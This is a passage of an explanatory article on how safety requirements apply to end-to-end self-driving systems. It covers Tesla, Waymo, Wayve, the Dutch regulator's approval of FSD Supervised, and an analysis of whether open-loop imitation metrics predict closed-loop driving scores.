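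End-to-end training replaces these requirements with one target, usually what a human driver did in the same situation. Training adjusts the weights in all three parts together to bring the planned path closer to the driver's. Perception passes on whatever numbers help the later parts match the driver, and it no longer has to produce a list of pedestrians. Nobody has defined what those numbers mean, so a limit of 50 centimetres cannot be applied to them.

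Designs differ in how much of the old structure they keep. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, not an architecture. Engineers can keep separate parts that output objects and still train them together. SparseDrive, the planner whose collision rate fell by 30 per cent with a safety-weighted loss, is built this way. The loss could work only because SparseDrive still outputs boxes around objects.

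### Why Tesla dropped its driving code

In version 12 of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, Tesla replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code for city streets with a single network trained on millions of video clips, according to release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, later explained the decision in a post. One reason he gave, quoted in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, is that the interface between perception, prediction and planning is "ill-defined".

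Elluswamy's other reason is that human values are hard to write as code. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* gives the example of a puddle that a car could avoid by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. A programmer would have to decide how deep a puddle justifies the manoeuvre and how far away the oncoming traffic must be. Elluswamy argues that a network learns such judgements from human driving data.

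Training on recordings of human driving is a serious answer to the semantic gap, because a network can learn exceptions that nobody wrote down, such as crossing a solid white line to pass an obstacle. However, drivers also speed and follow too closely, so the recordings do not always show what the people who set a safety requirement want. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, illustrates its *Q&A* (2026) on Tesla's system with a picture labelled "Tesla FSD exceeding speed limit", though one picture does not show how often this happens or why. Developers can remove clips of bad driving, but somebody then has to decide which habits are bad, which is part of the specification that training on human data was supposed to make unnecessary.

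### Keeping objects as an intermediate output

Waymo also trains its network end to end but keeps some outputs that people can interpret. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the network's parts exchange learned numbers and also produce explicit objects and road elements. Engineers who know what was in a scene can check whether the network listed those objects, so they can again apply a requirement on recall.

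The list only partly restores the old chain of requirements. In a strictly modular car, the planner receives only the list. Waymo's planner also receives the learned numbers, so it could brake for a pedestrian missing from the list or fail to brake for one on it. Perfect recall would not guarantee a safe plan, even if the planner worked perfectly whenever it used the list.

Waymo deals with this partly through a separate system in the car that compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that violate a limit or risk a collision (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). Engineers can write requirements for such a check, as they can for Salay and Czarnecki's safety envelope, although Waymo's version uses AI.

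Waymo calls the check independent, but in its 2025 description, the part of the network that generates paths also generates signals for validating them. If the check relies on those signals, an error in perception could affect both the paths and the check. The same concern applies to testing. Waymo uses an AI "Critic" to find bad driving so that the driving network does not evaluate itself, but it derives the driving network, the Critic and the simulator from one underlying model. All three could miss the same problems, and Waymo does not report in either post how often they fail together.

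The British company Wayve favours a single network, but its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that developers cannot just add data and hope the errors go away. He wants a design that is functionally safe and supports a "behavioral safety case", an argument about how the car behaves. Understanding AI reported that a Wayve diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but found no details of how it works.

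### How a regulator sets requirements for the whole car

UN Regulation 171, which contains the European rules for driver assistance, sets specific limits and tests. In *ADAS L2 developments*, slides from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) explain that end-to-end systems may not meet all of them. Engineers cannot always hold such a system to a fixed limit, and traditional tests rely on a system behaving the same way each time.

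RDW therefore uses Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology. The manufacturer has to explain why its technology is incompatible with a rule, describe what it has done to ensure "at least an equivalent level of safety", and prove this with test results. RDW checks the evidence by examining the simulation tools and driving on test tracks and public roads.

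The exemption requires someone to work out what the rule was for. Suppose a rule limited how long a lane change may take. To show that a car that sometimes takes longer is equally safe, the manufacturer would have to know whether the limit was meant to protect the traffic behind or to stop the car straddling two lanes. The slides list "Test case vs intention" among the points to assess but do not explain how to compare the two.

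In April 2026, RDW approved Tesla's FSD Supervised by this route. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes a comparison between recent Teslas without the system and test vehicles with it, more than 1,000 test runs by RDW itself, and data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. That distance is less than a sixth of what the earlier example required to check a rate of ordinary collisions. RDW also has Tesla report monthly instead of yearly. By June, when the explanation appeared, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without what RDW calls "relevant incidents", a term the explanation does not define.

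This evidence covers the car and its driver together. RDW stresses that the driver remains responsible and attributes the system's safety compared with other assistance systems to strict monitoring of the driver's attention. In the refinement rule, an attentive driver is one of the assumptions K, and the results show little about what the network would do without one. The results also do not carry over to American cars, because RDW says that the European software is not comparable. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that a meeting expected to consider EU-wide approval has moved to 15 December.

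Rules for driverless cars are moving in the same direction. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a UN forum adopted a regulation requiring manufacturers to demonstrate, through a safety case, that their system poses no unreasonable risk. A UN session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, describes the drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use. A manufacturer can meet such a rule whether or not its system has internal components, but it has to find its own safety argument for either design.

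### Whether fewer requirements lose less intent

Burton and co-authors wrote in 2026 that they expect end-to-end systems to challenge assurance methods severely, because these systems have no component to which engineers can allocate a requirement. Many of the methods described so far support that view. Misperception patterns and perception contracts both start from the output of a perception component. Without that output, engineers cannot use them to work out which errors are dangerous, and they cannot tell from an unexplained crash in a test which part to repair.

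The counterargument is that each internal requirement adds another chance of losing the intent. In York's lane-centring study, the limit on consecutive errors disappeared when the perception requirement was restated as recall. In the stop-sign example, a precision score replaced the 1.2-metre limit. A company can avoid both conversions by testing whether the car leaves its lane or stops at the sign.

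This works for failures common enough to appear in tests. Waymo has come closest to applying it to rare ones. In its 2025 post, after well over 100 million miles without a driver, it reported less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. But those miles cover many versions of the software, and Waymo needed evidence of safety before it could drive them. It still uses intermediate outputs to get that evidence for each new version. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads its onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, though Waymo competes with the companies that use them.

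Developers who test the whole car must still convert the safety requirement into a training target. They cannot train a network on a crash rate that takes millions of kilometres to measure, so they need a target that they can calculate for each example. If that target is human driving, "the car shall stop if a pedestrian is crossing" becomes "plan the path that the driver took" in a single step.

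### Human driving as a training target

The simplest way to measure how well a network imitates a human driver is to average the distance between the positions it plans for the next few seconds and the positions the driver reached. Like the IoU of the two boxes around the truck, this average doesn't reflect the direction of an error, so a plan that hits a cyclist can score the same as one that leaves the cyclist extra room.

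Averaging over drivers can make this worse. Suppose half of the drivers pass an obstacle 2 metres to the left of its centre and half pass 2 metres to the right. A plan to go left has an average squared distance of (0 + 16) / 2 = 8 square metres from what the drivers did. For a plan to drive straight into the obstacle, the average is 4 square metres, so a network trained to minimise the average squared distance would steer into the obstacle. Planners that output several paths, each with a probability, can avoid this problem.

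A network can also imitate well without using the camera. Wang, Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a simple network received only the car's own motion, such as its speed and acceleration. It matched the best published results for distance on the nuScenes recordings, although it had no information about other road users.

Finally, small errors can accumulate. A plan that ends 10 centimetres to the right of the human path after four seconds would score well. If the network repeated this error without correcting it, the car in York's study would use up its 0.95 metres of room in less than 40 seconds. Human drivers rarely drift that far, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover.

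Waymo also uses reinforcement learning, in which the network drives in simulation and receives rewards or penalties for what it does. This teaches it to deal with the consequences of its own errors, but somebody has to choose the rewards.

### Eight driving methods in open and closed loop

An open-loop test gives a network a recorded scene and scores its plan without carrying it out. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car follows the plan, and where the car goes affects what the network receives next. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results to find out whether scores on the cheaper open-loop tests predict scores on closed-loop tests.

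Their closed-loop measure was the driving score from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. For each route, the score multiplies the share that the car completed by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian. For the open-loop side, they used distance from the human path and a newer score from NAVSIM, which evaluates four-second plans in recorded traffic:

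score = N × D × (5T + 2C + 5E) / 12.

N is 1 if the car causes no collision, and D is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. T stands for keeping enough time to avoid a collision, C for comfort and E for progress along the route. A plan that causes a collision normally scores 0. A plan that makes no progress but is otherwise perfect scores 7/12, or 0.58.

Wang and colleagues then calculated rank correlations, which compare the order of the methods on two measures. A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, −1 means they are reversed, and 0 means they are unrelated. Because a shorter distance is supposed to be better, a useful distance measure would have a correlation close to −1.

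| Open-loop measure | Rank correlation with driving score | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human path | −0.36 | 7 |
| NAVSIM score | 0.90 | 8 |
| Progress only | 0.83 | 8 |
| Drivable area only | 0.71 | 8 |
| Time to collision only | 0.59 | 8 |
| No collision caused, only | 0.45 | 8 |

The result for distance has a p-value of 0.43, which means that if there were no relation, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong 43 per cent of the time. The seven pairs of numbers that Wang and colleagues print actually give a weaker correlation, about −0.14. UniAD, whose paths were closest to the human ones, drove second worst. But with seven methods, the usual 95 per cent interval around −0.36 runs from roughly −0.88 to 0.54, so a strong relation is still possible.

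Distance and the NAVSIM score were also calculated for different sets of methods, with different rules for penalising slow driving. Only three methods are in both sets. Distance ranks them in exactly the wrong order and the NAVSIM score ranks them correctly. This fits the general finding, but three methods are very little evidence. Waymo's researchers, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that lower open-loop loss was associated with fewer closed-loop failures among networks of the same design. Imitation accuracy may therefore be a reasonable guide for improving one design but a poor guide for choosing between designs.

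### Why the collision part predicts so little

Wang and colleagues attribute the rank correlation of 0.45 for collisions to a ceiling effect. Seven of the eight methods score between 97.8 and 98.6 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, and the other scores 99.5. A rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps, so a difference of 0.1 points, which could easily be due to chance, counts as much as a large one. The same system's driving score can also vary by about 5 points between runs.

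The exception is a method called SafeDrive, which has the best results for collisions, drivable area and time to collision but only the fifth-best driving score. Wang and colleagues suggest that it drives too cautiously and incurs penalties for being slow. Their data make this doubtful, because SafeDrive's progress is the third highest of the eight, ahead of two methods with better driving scores. The rules they adopted for these eight methods also report slow driving separately instead of deducting it from the score.

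Excluding SafeDrive raises the correlation for collisions from 0.45 to 0.67. The correlation for the drivable area rises to 0.93, slightly above the 0.89 for progress, so a safety measure becomes the best single predictor. Because removing one method changes which measure predicts best, these results are not a sound basis for preferring progress to safety. The correlation of 0.90 for the complete score is more reliable, but its 95 per cent interval still runs from about 0.53 to 0.98.

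The comparison does not directly test Burton and co-authors' claim, because it is not between end-to-end and modular systems. It is more relevant to the counterargument, which depends on developers being able to measure how well the whole car does what it is supposed to do. The NAVSIM result suggests that a score with explicit terms for safety and progress measures this better than distance from human driving does. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of such systems, still describes the public evidence as mostly benchmark results, and expects practical systems to need separate mechanisms that monitor or limit the network while it drives.

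The closed-loop score is not the safety requirement either. Each red light the car runs multiplies the score by 0.70, so running two lowers it slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does (0.49 against 0.50). Wang and colleagues did not compare the methods' open-loop collision results with how often they crashed in simulation, which would have been closer to what a safety engineer needs to know. Even the best of the eight methods at driving completed only 70 per cent of the routes without an offence. The routes are deliberately difficult, but a developer who wanted to use the score as a requirement would first have to derive the penalties and the mix of routes from the harm the car must not cause.
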